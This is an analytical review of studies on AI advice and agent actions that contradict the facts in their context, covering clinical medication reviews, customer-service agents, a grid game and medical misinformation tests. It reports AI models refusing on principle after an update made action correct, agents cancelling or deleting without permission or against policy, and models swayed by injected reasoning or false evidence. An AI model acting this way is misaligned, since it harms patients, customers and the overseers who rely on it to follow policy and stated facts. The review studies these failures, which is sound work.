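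Someone also has to decide which recommendations are wrong, and later events in the record may not show this. In one set of English records, when doctors coded a medication review as finding a problem, the patient's medicines changed within three months in 30.8% of cases. When they coded it as finding none, the figure was 30.2%. The researchers concluded that they needed a clinician to judge each case. The clinician needs a scale of severity, because a forgotten caution and a case of anaphylaxis should not count equally.

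### Two reviews of real records

Those English records come from Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded histories of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, without free-text notes. The model had to identify problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do.

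The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000:

- 100 met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing. Only about 4% of the test set did.
- 100 met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor.
- 100 more met no indicator. The model had flagged half of them and passed the other half.

They excluded 23 patients with poor data, which left 277. One clinician then reviewed each record with the model's output in view.

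The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, and 12 of the other 71. But its output was fully correct, with the right problems and the right response, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Reporting only the 100% sensitivity would make the model look much safer than it was.

The perfect sensitivity is also doubtful, because a clinician who reads the model's list first may miss whatever it omits. Normand and colleagues estimated this effect by running the model ten times per patient. It flagged 96.4% of flagged patients again, but left only 62.9% of unflagged patients unflagged. Given that inconsistency, they calculated that its output should match a fixed set of answers for about 87.8% of patients. The clinician agreed with the output for 95.7%, and Normand and colleagues attribute at least the 7.9-point difference to the clinician having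 seen it.

The sample contained far more risky prescribing than the population, so the 46.9% isn't a rate for ordinary patients either. The model also did worse on complicated patients. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for people on at most four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that clinicians were already using. Between July and September 2024, staff at 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive feedback. They did so in 36,670 consultations. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the replies, along with the clinicians' notes from before and after each reply.

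Only 14 of these 1,469 patients were aged 60 or over. Younger patients tend to have fewer diseases and take fewer medicines, so the Kenyan notes probably contained fewer conflicts for the model to miss than the English records did.

### Which failures involve a stated fact

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients. They classed 153 (86%) as contextual and 25 (14%) as factual. Their contextual group is much broader than failures that contradicted the context. It also includes cases in which the deciding information was missing from the record, and cases that depended on how British clinics work.

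The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on their descriptions and examples.

| Category | Failures | Example | Does a stated fact rule out the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too confident given the uncertainty | 51 | Withhold methotrexate without consulting a specialist | Rarely |
| Guideline not adjusted to the patient | 49 | Restart four kinds of heart medicine in a frail woman of 80 | Sometimes |
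| Misunderstanding of UK practice | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that together make up the dose | Rarely |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it | Sometimes |
| Factual error | 25 | Treat a heart drug as if it contained clopidogrel | Rarely |

In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model acted before gathering information it needed. This can be dangerous, but an action can't contradict a record because of a fact the record doesn't contain.

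The amitriptyline case is a good example of a recommendation that contradicts its context. The record showed that the woman took the drug every night, and it is ordinary medical knowledge that such a patient should reduce it gradually. The model gave similar advice for three other patients. For four more, it recommended stopping a treatment without arranging a replacement. It told one of these patients to stop her contraceptive pill first and discuss alternatives afterwards.

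The case of the frail 80-year-old woman is less certain. Her record noted her frailty and showed that the four kinds of medicine had stopped nine months earlier, which suggests a deliberate decision to simplify her care. But the records did not include patients' goals of care, so the model had to infer that decision.

All 49 failures in her category plus the eight cases of stopping a treatment unsafely make 57 of 178, or 32%. This is probably too high, because some of the 49 were missed chances to stop an unnecessary drug, which are omissions. But a few of the 30 misunderstandings might qualify, since the model sometimes assumed that a patient had taken a prescribed drug when the record showed otherwise. A clinician would have to recode the cases to get a reliable figure, but it would almost certainly be far below 86%.

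The Kenyan study has a category that sounds closer to the target. Its reviewers found hallucinated content, which they defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 of the 1,469 replies (3.4%). From the reviewers' comments, Agweyu and colleagues sorted these into four groups:

- 14 misread a drug name or an abbreviation. One reply took "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.
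- 8 contradicted the clinician's notes.
- 8 misinterpreted a measurement, for example by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude.
- 20 had comments too vague to classify.

The eight contradictions are 0.5% of the replies. In the one example the study describes, the model wrote that the patient had no signs of dehydration, but the note did not mention hydration. The model invented a finding rather than contradicting the note, so there may be fewer than eight real contradictions.

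The 0.5% could also be far too low as a measure of contradictory advice, because a bare instruction to give a forbidden drug contains no false claim. The reviewers would more likely have counted it as a harmful recommendation, which they recorded separately.

### Severity and what clinicians did with the advice

The Kenyan reviewers judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was inappropriate medication (54 cases), followed by cases in which the model left out an important possible diagnosis (37). Any drugs that the notes ruled out would most likely be among the 54 medication cases, but Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many of these conflicted with the notes.

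A check against guidelines would have missed most of the harmful replies. The reviewers rated 1,455 of the 1,469 replies as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. Only 14 were not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies were among those rated in line.

Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. The reviewers inferred this from the final notes, so some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they read the reply. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed. This is reassuring, but with only 67 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%.

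In the English study by Normand and colleagues, clinicians graded the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. They expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

They present these as percentages of the failures, but no whole number out of 178 gives 43.5%. The figures match 71, 64, 11 and 1 out of 147, the number of patients whose output was not fully correct. The grades therefore seem to apply to patients rather than failures, so a patient with two failures counts once, though the difference is small here.

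The two severity scales measure different things. "Moderate harm" in the English study refers to a predicted outcome, such as the need for more treatment, while "major safety concern" in the Kenyan study refers to how worried a reviewer was. Converting between the scales would require grading the same replies on both.

### Scoring evidence and action separately

Neither review shows whether the model overlooked a fact or found it and failed to act on it. WARD, the test introduced in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, scores finding and acting separately. It uses the hospital records of 40 patients, covering 95 admissions, and stops at 240 points where a decision was due, such as the arrival of a biopsy result. At each point, the model receives the record up to that date and lists the relevant evidence, the patient's current state and the next actions. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and 20 physicians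 reviewed them.

Twelve models produced answers that the researchers could score. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Evidence | Patient state | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 63.4 | 23.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.2 | 19.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9 | 27.9 | 21.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.7 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| Median of 12 models | 48.4 | 17.7 | 11.8 |

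GPT-5.1 was much better than GPT-5.6 Terra at finding evidence but much worse at choosing actions. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between finding evidence and linking it to conclusions was 0.80. Finding evidence correlated less with performance on patient state (0.53) and next actions (0.37). With only 12 models, a correlation below about 0.59 could be due to chance, so the strength of these two weaker relationships is uncertain.

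The low scores for actions also partly reflect strict marking. An action that matches the reference but omits one clinically relevant detail gets no credit. Three physicians completed 50 of the 240 items under the same rules, and on average they beat the models by 9.7 points for linking evidence, 13.4 for patient state and 19.2 for next actions. The models averaged about 12 for actions across all 240 items, so the physicians scored only about 31 if those 50 were typical. The physicians' lead is more informative than the raw scores, and its growth from step to step suggests that the models do fall further behind at the later steps.

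One of WARD's measures has a denominator close to the ideal, because it includes only the conclusions and critical actions for which the model had already identified some of the supporting evidence. The share of these that the model then missed or contradicted ranged from 74.5% to 90.9%. But this combines omissions, such as leaving out a repeat blood test after a low count, with advice that may contradict the record, such as full-dose chemotherapy despite that count.

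An LLM judge compares each answer with the reference and labels the pair, for example as equivalent or contradictory. The judge abstains if the wording is too ambiguous to label, and a human resolves the case. In calibration, the main judge matched clinicians' labels on 86.5% of pairs.

However, the judge does not receive the patient's record, so "contradictory" here means that an answer conflicts with the reference answer. If the physicians chose one of two acceptable treatments, a model's advice against it would contradict the reference answer but not the record.

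One of the published cases does fit the definition. Qwen3-14B judged that a patient with a breast lesion was ready for discharge or follow-up and listed nothing outstanding, although the pathology result had not come back. The record ruled out stopping at that point. The model later gave the correct diagnosis of breast cancer, so a test that scored only the final diagnosis would have missed the error.

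### Labelling the answers in advance

Researchers can avoid grading free text by labelling every possible answer before any model runs. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this with RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist wrote a short explanation supporting the right answer to each question, then gave each of the 865 answer options three yes-or-no labels:

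- High-risk: acting on the option could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement (289 options).
- Unsafe: the option itself directly supports an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation (85 options).
- Contradictory: the option directly contradicts the radiologist's explanation (342 options).

Thirty-four models answered every question under six conditions, which differed in the information supplied. The retrieved material came from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In the table, an answer is "confident dangerous" if it is wrong, has a high-risk or unsafe label, and the model gave it consistently over repeated runs. For most models, consistency meant giving the same answer in at least 19 of 20 runs on a four-option question. The last column is calculated from the published averages, and all figures are percentages.

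| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk | Contradictory | Confident dangerous | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 45 |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 44 |
| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 47 |
| Retrieved passages | 76.0 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 40 |
| Report from a search agent | 78.1 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 47 |
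| As many passages as fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 41 |

Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly when the models were given the search agent's report instead of retrieved passages. They were 2.1 points more accurate with the report and gave fewer contradictory answers, but their high-risk errors rose from 9.6% to 10.3% and their confident dangerous answers from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the agent and might get a larger number of confident mistakes.

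"Diverge" seems too strong a word for high-risk errors, though. The increase of 0.7 points is between one and two questions out of 200, and Wind and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so the number of high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with the total number of errors. The evidence of divergence is stronger for confident dangerous answers.

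For the contradictory column, the radiologist judged contradiction only against the explanation, which the models received in two of the six conditions. The 12.7% for the condition with no information therefore measures conflict with a text that the models never saw. Only the 2.3% and 2.6% measure contradiction of the context. Most of the questions also ask for a diagnosis, not a recommendation.

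Those two rates are also averages over all 200 questions, although only 149 have a contradictory option. Counting only those 149 raises the 2.3% to 3.1%. Both figures are probably lower than the rate in a hospital would be, because the radiologist wrote each explanation to support the right answer.

The labels are uncertain. A second radiologist relabelled all 865 options without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on whether an option was contradictory in only 61.7% of cases. A different labeller could therefore have produced quite different rates.

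The results also depend on the choice of questions. With no information supplied, 15 of the 200 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors, and all 34 models chose a contradictory answer to one of them. Leaving out a few such questions would make every model look safer.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Who labels | Closest figure to contradictory advice | What it can miss |
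|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normand and colleagues | Failures | Failures in 277 selected patients | One clinician who saw the output | Roughly 57 of 178, probably fewer | Problems that the model and the clinician both overlooked |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Replies | All 1,469 reviewed replies | A panel of physicians | 8 of 1,469 | Whether a harmful recommendation conflicted with the notes |
| *Seeing Is Not Acting* | Conclusions and critical actions | Those whose evidence the model had found | An LLM judge using physicians' answers | 74.5% to 90.9% missed or contradicted | Which answers conflict with the record itself |
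| Wind and colleagues | Chosen answers | All 200 questions | One radiologist, in advance | 2.3% with the explanation supplied | Bad advice that is not among the options |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. Another hospital could use the Kenyan rate only if it knew how many of the notes contained a conflict that the model could miss, which the study doesn't report. The eight real contradictions would be about 5% of those notes if one note in ten contained a conflict, but close to 0.5% if nearly all did. The four studies also used different models, so their rates would not describe a single system even if they shared a unit and denominator.

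The designs are more useful combined in a single study. Researchers could search real records for patients whose stated facts rule out a common treatment, then add matched controls and a counterfactual version of each record. Two clinicians could list the forbidden actions for each patient before any model answers, which would prevent the anchoring in the English study. They could then label the models' free-text replies independently.

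Selecting patients this way also greatly reduces labelling. If 10% of patients have a conflict and the model fails on 8% of those, clinicians would have to review 1,000 unselected patients to find about eight failures, but only 100 selected ones. Eight failures in 100 patients are still too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. With 32 failures in 400 patients, it runs from about 6% to 11%. A hospital would need more than 400 patients with a conflict to distinguish a model with an 8% failure rate from one with a 5% rate.

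## The same failure in agents and decisions outside medicine

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through software, such as cancelling a booking, as well as write replies. A program can often check what an agent did, whereas clinicians have to read free-text advice to judge it. The definition of a context-contradicting recommendation applies to agents if "the agent takes the action" replaces "the output endorses an action". The context can be a company policy, a map, a monitor's readings or a device's manual.

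| Context | Stated facts | Action they rule out | Bridging knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline policy and a booking | No cancelling a basic fare after 24 hours; this one is three days old | Cancel the ticket | Almost none |
| Map of a grid | There is a wall to the right | Move right | Walls block movement |
| Monitor on a file server | A process is scrambling thousands of files | Wait for someone to review it | This is how ransomware behaves |
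| Manual for a brain-activity headset | All the electrodes are towards the back of the head | Report activity at the front | Which areas each electrode covers |

### Customer-service agents that break written policies

The versions of τ-bench give an agent a company's policy, tools for changing bookings or orders, and a simulated customer. The policy is in the prompt, so an agent that looks up a booking and then cancels it in violation of the policy has contradicted its context.

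One version, τ³-bench, has 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the benchmark's policies require agents to get confirmation before making changes, check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or return, and follow communication guidelines.

Agents differ in how well they follow such rules. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 11 agents compliance scores between 0.78 and 0.99. The three agents with the highest task accuracy scored at least 0.97, and the two with the lowest scored 0.78. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks, and all three got every decision right. Their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100% on a larger set of invented cases with explicit rules.

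Princeton's agents had to hold a whole conversation with a customer, whereas Pochampally's models faced one decision at a time. Some agents may therefore apply a rule correctly in a single decision but fail to apply it during a long task. The two tests also used different tasks and perhaps models of different ability, so confirming this would require giving the same models a single-decision version and a full-conversation version of the same task.

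The customer may also talk the agent into a violation. A rubric in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) counts a violation as persuasion-driven only if it comes after the customer tried to persuade the agent and gives them what they asked for. An agent that cancels a ticket without any pressure makes a different mistake, more like the oversight errors in prescribing.

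### Checking an action with a program

Suppose an agent cancels the three-day-old ticket in the table. A program can catch this in three steps:

1. Read the log for the name of the tool and the booking number.
2. Look up the fare and the time of purchase.
3. Report a violation if the fare is basic and more than 24 hours have passed.

With free-text advice, a detector first has to work out whether the reply endorses an action or only mentions it. This step is unnecessary with an agent's log, which records the action itself. The policy also states most of the bridging knowledge, and a developer has to code each rule only once.

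The same program can run before the tool does and block the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that this helps when the tool does not enforce the policy itself. Some tools reject a forbidden request with an error and change nothing, but others check only that the booking exists and then cancel it. The paper calls such a cancellation a silent policy violation because nothing in the system signals a problem.

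A program can check only rules with objective criteria, and many rules concern the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that a company may require an agent to verify, offer or confirm something before it acts. The criteria in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, forbid an irreversible change until the agent has disclosed any fee that the policy requires it to mention and the customer has clearly asked for the change. A person or another language model has to read the dialogue to judge whether the agent followed such rules. The log of tool calls also omits bad advice that leads to no action. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't have a refund, the database stays the same.

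Many tests check even less, because they compare only the final state of the database with the expected one. The τ²-bench scorer, for example, does not check whether agents follow the rule to authenticate the customer before accessing product data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail trials and found that agents broke this rule in 17, of which 13 still received full marks.

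An agent can also follow its policy and still be marked wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the airline tasks explains that its version keeps only 26 of the original 50, partly because some answer keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a run that τ-bench marked as faulty because the agent called a tool that did not exist, although it had followed every airline rule.

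Checking programs can have bugs too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that a program for labelling τ-bench logs matched each action to its result by ID number, but most of the logs reused these numbers. The program paired some completed actions with unrelated results, so the team had to correct the labels. A check can also be too literal. When Pochampally compared agents' tool calls with the expected ones, an exact-match check accepted 600 of 1,011. Two reviewers who read a sample estimated that about 95% carried out the intended action.

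A program with access to the company's database can also flag an agent for ignoring a fact it never received. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models broke policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases, but the facts that made their actions violations were missing from their context. These are real violations that a company would want to prevent, but they don't contradict anything the agent had been given. To count contradictions, a researcher also needs a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

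### Moving into a wall

A log shows that an agent did something its context ruled out, but not whether the model could have stated the relevant fact at the time. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a small game. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each of 3,194 steps, it received the full map, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves.

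The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes on its activations to predict its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They also asked it direct questions in a separate request, such as whether there was a wall immediately to its left.

To measure the gap between belief and action, they inferred from the model's past moves how much it appeared to value each state of the game. For a chosen move a, the gap is

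$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

where V(a) is the inferred value of the state that the move leads to, averaged over the states that the probes consider possible. R is 0 if the model made the best move given its apparent beliefs. In the paper's worked example, moving up is worth 3.95 and the chosen move, right, is worth 2.47, so R is 1.48.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. This suggests that reasoning made its moves more consistent with its beliefs, but the measure is not very reliable. On states held back from training, the inferred values correctly predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. A move could therefore appear to conflict with the model's beliefs because the researchers had misjudged its preferences. They also fitted the two sets of values separately,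 so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

R is not a percentage, and Okcu and colleagues do not report how often belief and action diverged overall. In the three clearest cases, the model tried to move into a blocked cell but correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. This matches the clinical cases where models state a fact correctly but make a recommendation that contradicts it. The evidence also has the same weakness, because asking the question may prompt the model to use information that it did not use when it chose the move.

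A related result has a larger sample but is weaker evidence of this failure. While the model reasoned, its preferred move changed from a good one to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, its answers to all six questions about walls, the key and the door remained correct. However, a worse move may only mean a longer route, which wouldn't contradict anything on the map.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and inserted one sentence, written as if the model had rechecked the grid and found its second choice correct. They looked at 201 interruptions in which the suggested move differed from the one the model had originally made.

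| Probability of the move the model originally went on to make | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the suggestion mattered. GPT-4o responded similarly when Ashrafi and Daneshjou falsely told it that it had earlier judged a cancer drug effective. But a customer or a web page can't normally insert text into a model's reasoning, so the move experiment doesn't show that agents are this easy to mislead from outside. The experiment also forced a choice right after the inserted sentence, and the model might have detected the error with more time to reason.

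Pochampally found a different gap, between what ten models said they should do and what they did. He showed each one a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and asked whether it should go ahead or get the user's permission. He then gave the same scenarios as tasks to complete with tools. Every model chose to ask the user less often in the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. Most of these scenarios also had no rule that settled the matter, so acting without asking was often careless but didn't contradict anything in the context.

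### When a new fact reverses the right choice

An agent can also go wrong by following a sensible rule after the situation has changed. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested this with 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas. Each model answered the original question and then a version with an added update that made a different option correct. Their measure of brittleness is

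$$\text{brittleness} = P(\text{old answer after the update} \mid \text{old answer before it})$$

Brittleness counts only questions the model answered correctly at first, so it separates rigidity from general inaccuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 120 of 125 dilemmas about scarce resources correctly. After the update, it kept the old answer on 108 of those 120, a brittleness of 90%. Qwen3-32B was almost as accurate on the original questions, but its brittleness was 13.7%.

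Across all the dilemmas, 12 models averaged 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on everyday questions with similar updates. Some of that difference may come from the updates, which a language model wrote. Its instructions required an unambiguous new answer for the everyday questions but allowed ethical ambiguity in the dilemmas. Human reviewers also judged that 5 of 88 dilemma updates did not make the new answer correct.

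To find out why models kept the old answer, Choi and Kwon had an LLM judge classify 121 written failures from 11 models. Ten of the models acknowledged the update every time, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 59% of its failures. Choi and Kwon omit this exception when they state in their summary that the models always acknowledged the update. The table gives approximate counts, and a reply can appear in more than one row.

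| Kind of failure | What the reply contains | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of the fact | No use of the update | 11, all from Llama-3.1-8B |
| Refusal on principle | A statement that it will not take this kind of action whatever the situation | 92 |
| Distrust of the fact | A claim that the update is invented or manipulative | 16, of which 14 are from Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Choi and Kwon conclude that comprehension was not the limiting factor. The traces show that most of the models noticed the update, which distinguishes these failures from the allergy errors in *RxEval*. Repeating the fact at the end of the prompt would probably do little to help a model that had already discussed it and still refused. But a model can acknowledge a fact without working out its consequences, so some of the failures could involve poor reasoning.

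A refusal on principle doesn't always contradict the context. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to run a hidden process even though this meant losing a major research result. The stated facts don't settle whether deception is acceptable for that purpose, so any disagreement with the refusal is about values. But a model that leaves ransomware running because it never stops processes without approval does contradict its context, since its caution no longer protects anyone.

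Distrust may also be reasonable, because an update in the text that calls for an unusual action looks much like an attempt to manipulate the model. Choi and Kwon argue against this explanation, partly by citing 24 further cases in which the update is a reading from a sensor or monitor. But the results in their appendix undermine the argument. When six models chose between acting and waiting in these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose wrongly, and the worst model did so only 4.7% of the time. The cases were simpler than the dilemmas, so the source of the update may not be the only reason the models did better.

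These cases were more useful for testing detectors. They cover computer incidents, data operations, industrial equipment and finance, where one mistake was to let an unauthorised payout of $2.4 million go through. In each case, the mistake was to stick with the cautious choice from before the update, such as waiting for review. Three checkers that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24 mistakes. An LLM judge that also received the current readings caught all 24 and did not flag any of the 24 correct actions. The judge's perfect score is partly because the cases were short and had one obvious warning sign. The other checkers' failure was to be expected, because a checker can't tell that "wait for review" is harmful without knowing that a program is destroying the files.

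### An agent that must stay within its hardware

For some agents, the main danger is claiming to do something their equipment can't. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a headset that records electrical activity in the brain through seven electrodes, all towards the back of the head. Ordinary programs do the calculations, and a language model explains the results. The model must not claim more than the electrodes can measure, the software can compute, the results contain or the science supports.

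The team wrote 36 questions and put them to two models with four different amounts of context. The models had to decide whether each request was supported, possible with caveats, unsupported, or not yet available in the software. A reply counted as safe if it gave the right label, included at least two-thirds of the required facts and made none of the listed false claims.

| Context | Right label | Safe replies | Feasible requests rejected |
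|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 58.3% | 26.4% | 20 of 34 |
| Hardware description | 70.8% | 45.8% | 12 of 34 |
| Hardware and software descriptions | 76.4% | 68.1% | 8 of 34 |
| All of these, plus scientific limits, policies and examples | 79.2% | 66.7% | 6 of 34 |

The last column differs from the rates that Xu and colleagues published. They report that the models rejected 27.8% of feasible requests with general instructions and 8.3% with the full context. Those percentages fit only if the denominator is all 72 replies, including replies to requests the models should have rejected. Among the 34 replies to feasible requests, the rates are 59% and 18%.

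The full context produced slightly fewer safe replies than the hardware and software descriptions alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra warnings and examples may distract a model or make it too cautious, and they recommend supplying only the documents relevant to each question. Their advice is sensible, but the difference is one reply out of 72, so chance could easily explain it. The results are better evidence that the added documents did not clearly improve safety than that they reduced it.

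Few of the 24 unsafe replies with full context were dangerous. Nine had the right label but left out required facts, and seven approved a request without the necessary caveat. Only one accepted something the documents ruled out, claiming that a program could combine data from a batch of trials. Six turned down requests that the headset could at least partly fulfil. The headset's maker wrote the questions and the scoring rules, and each model answered each question only once per context, so another set of questions could give quite different rates.

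## When the information in the context is wrong

The definition of a context-contradicting recommendation takes the facts in the context as given, but some of them are false. A record may list an allergy the patient never had, a search may return an outdated or fraudulent article, or a patient may give two incompatible accounts of the same week. The main objection to counting every contradiction as a fault is that a model can harm someone by following false information and can be right when it departs from it. When researchers deliberately supply bad information, models mostly follow it, although some of these tests count a model as failing when it did what the prompt asked.

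### Trials of mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, began with 203 questions about real treatments. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with a comparison, and came with reports of randomised trials that experts considered sufficient to answer it. The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials. For example, the blood-pressure drug amlodipine could become:

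- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- an unrelated medical treatment, such as insulin
- an object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Nine models answered the 809 altered questions under four conditions: with the question alone, with the trials, with the trials and an instruction to act as an experienced clinician, and with the trials and an instruction to be sceptical. The models could always answer "uncertain".

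Without the trials, models sometimes treated the altered treatments as doubtful. With the trials, they gave much the same answers as for the real treatments, whether the replacement was a nonsense word or a poison. The clinician instruction made no difference. The sceptical instruction produced more "uncertain" answers, but the increase from real to altered treatments was less than 13 percentage points for every model. When the prompt included trials of a poison, up to 80% of the models' explanations showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

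Mo and colleagues also tried explicit warnings on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the researchers added its flags to the prompt. In a separate test, they added the answer the model had given before it received the trials. Both changes slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. This is surprising, given how readily models followed a quoted conclusion in Ashrafi and Daneshjou's study. The difference may be that these questions asked what the trials had found.

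That wording also limits what the results show. A model that answers "lower" to a question about blood pressure and mustard gas may have read the trials correctly, without recommending that anyone inhale the gas. Accepting "blirbex" is also reasonable, since new drugs have unfamiliar names. The study is good evidence that models rarely warn about absurd or dangerous evidence, but weaker evidence that they would recommend a poison to a patient. Mo and colleagues do not claim to know how a model should respond in every case.

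### False statements in notes and exam questions

Errors in real records are more likely to look like ordinary advice. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested models on such errors in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. The study also used 140 health myths from public forums and a set of invented clinical cases. The basic prompt asked models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, which gave them some warning.

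According to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, the 20 models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of cases with discharge notes but only 8.9% with Reddit posts. GPT-4o did best, at 10.6% overall. (The university's press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, refers to nine models instead of 20.)

In the release, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap in acceptance rates between notes and Reddit posts doesn't establish this, because the false statements were different. One note advised patients to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, which is harder to recognise as false than a forum post about rectal garlic. Models also accepted few of the false claims in the invented cases, although physicians had written those too. Changing the framing of the same statement provides better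 evidence. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement, and fell by almost 20 points when it added that many people supported it.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether false information changes a model's medical answers. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions and used a language model to write a false sentence supporting each wrong option. Adding one of these sentences lowered the average accuracy of 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, mostly to the option that the false sentence supported.

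The effect depended on the sentence's apparent source and its content. Every sentence has both, so the two halves of the table cover the same sentences.

| False sentence | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Source: a guideline, discharge note or senior doctor | 69.5% |
| Source: none given | 65.2% |
| Source: the patient | 18.5% |
| Content: an invented contraindication or exception | 64.1% |
| Content: a false numerical threshold | 60.9% |
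| Content: an irrelevant detail | 20.9% |

A false contraindication in the context can cause the reverse of the penicillin problem. If a retrieved page wrongly states that levofloxacin is unsafe after penicillin anaphylaxis, a model may advise the woman's doctor against a good drug. A detector that only compares the advice with the context would miss this error because the two agree.

Warning three models that added information might be false helped somewhat, reducing the share of correct answers they lost by 10 to 14 points on a sample of 600 questions. Web search cut Gemini-3.1-Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1% on a small set of hard questions, but the smaller Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. Supplying the truth alongside the falsehoods helped most. When the prompt included a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every other option, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost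 back to normal, although models still lost 18.7% of their correct answers.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed 89 of the questions with the false sentence added. They agreed that the original answer was still right in 75 (84%) and judged the sentence clearly false in only 65. The panel also found potential for serious harm in 34 of 89 model replies, but that sample seems to consist mostly of failures. At least 75 of the replies were wrong, whereas the three models involved lost 36% to 65% of their correct answers in the full test.

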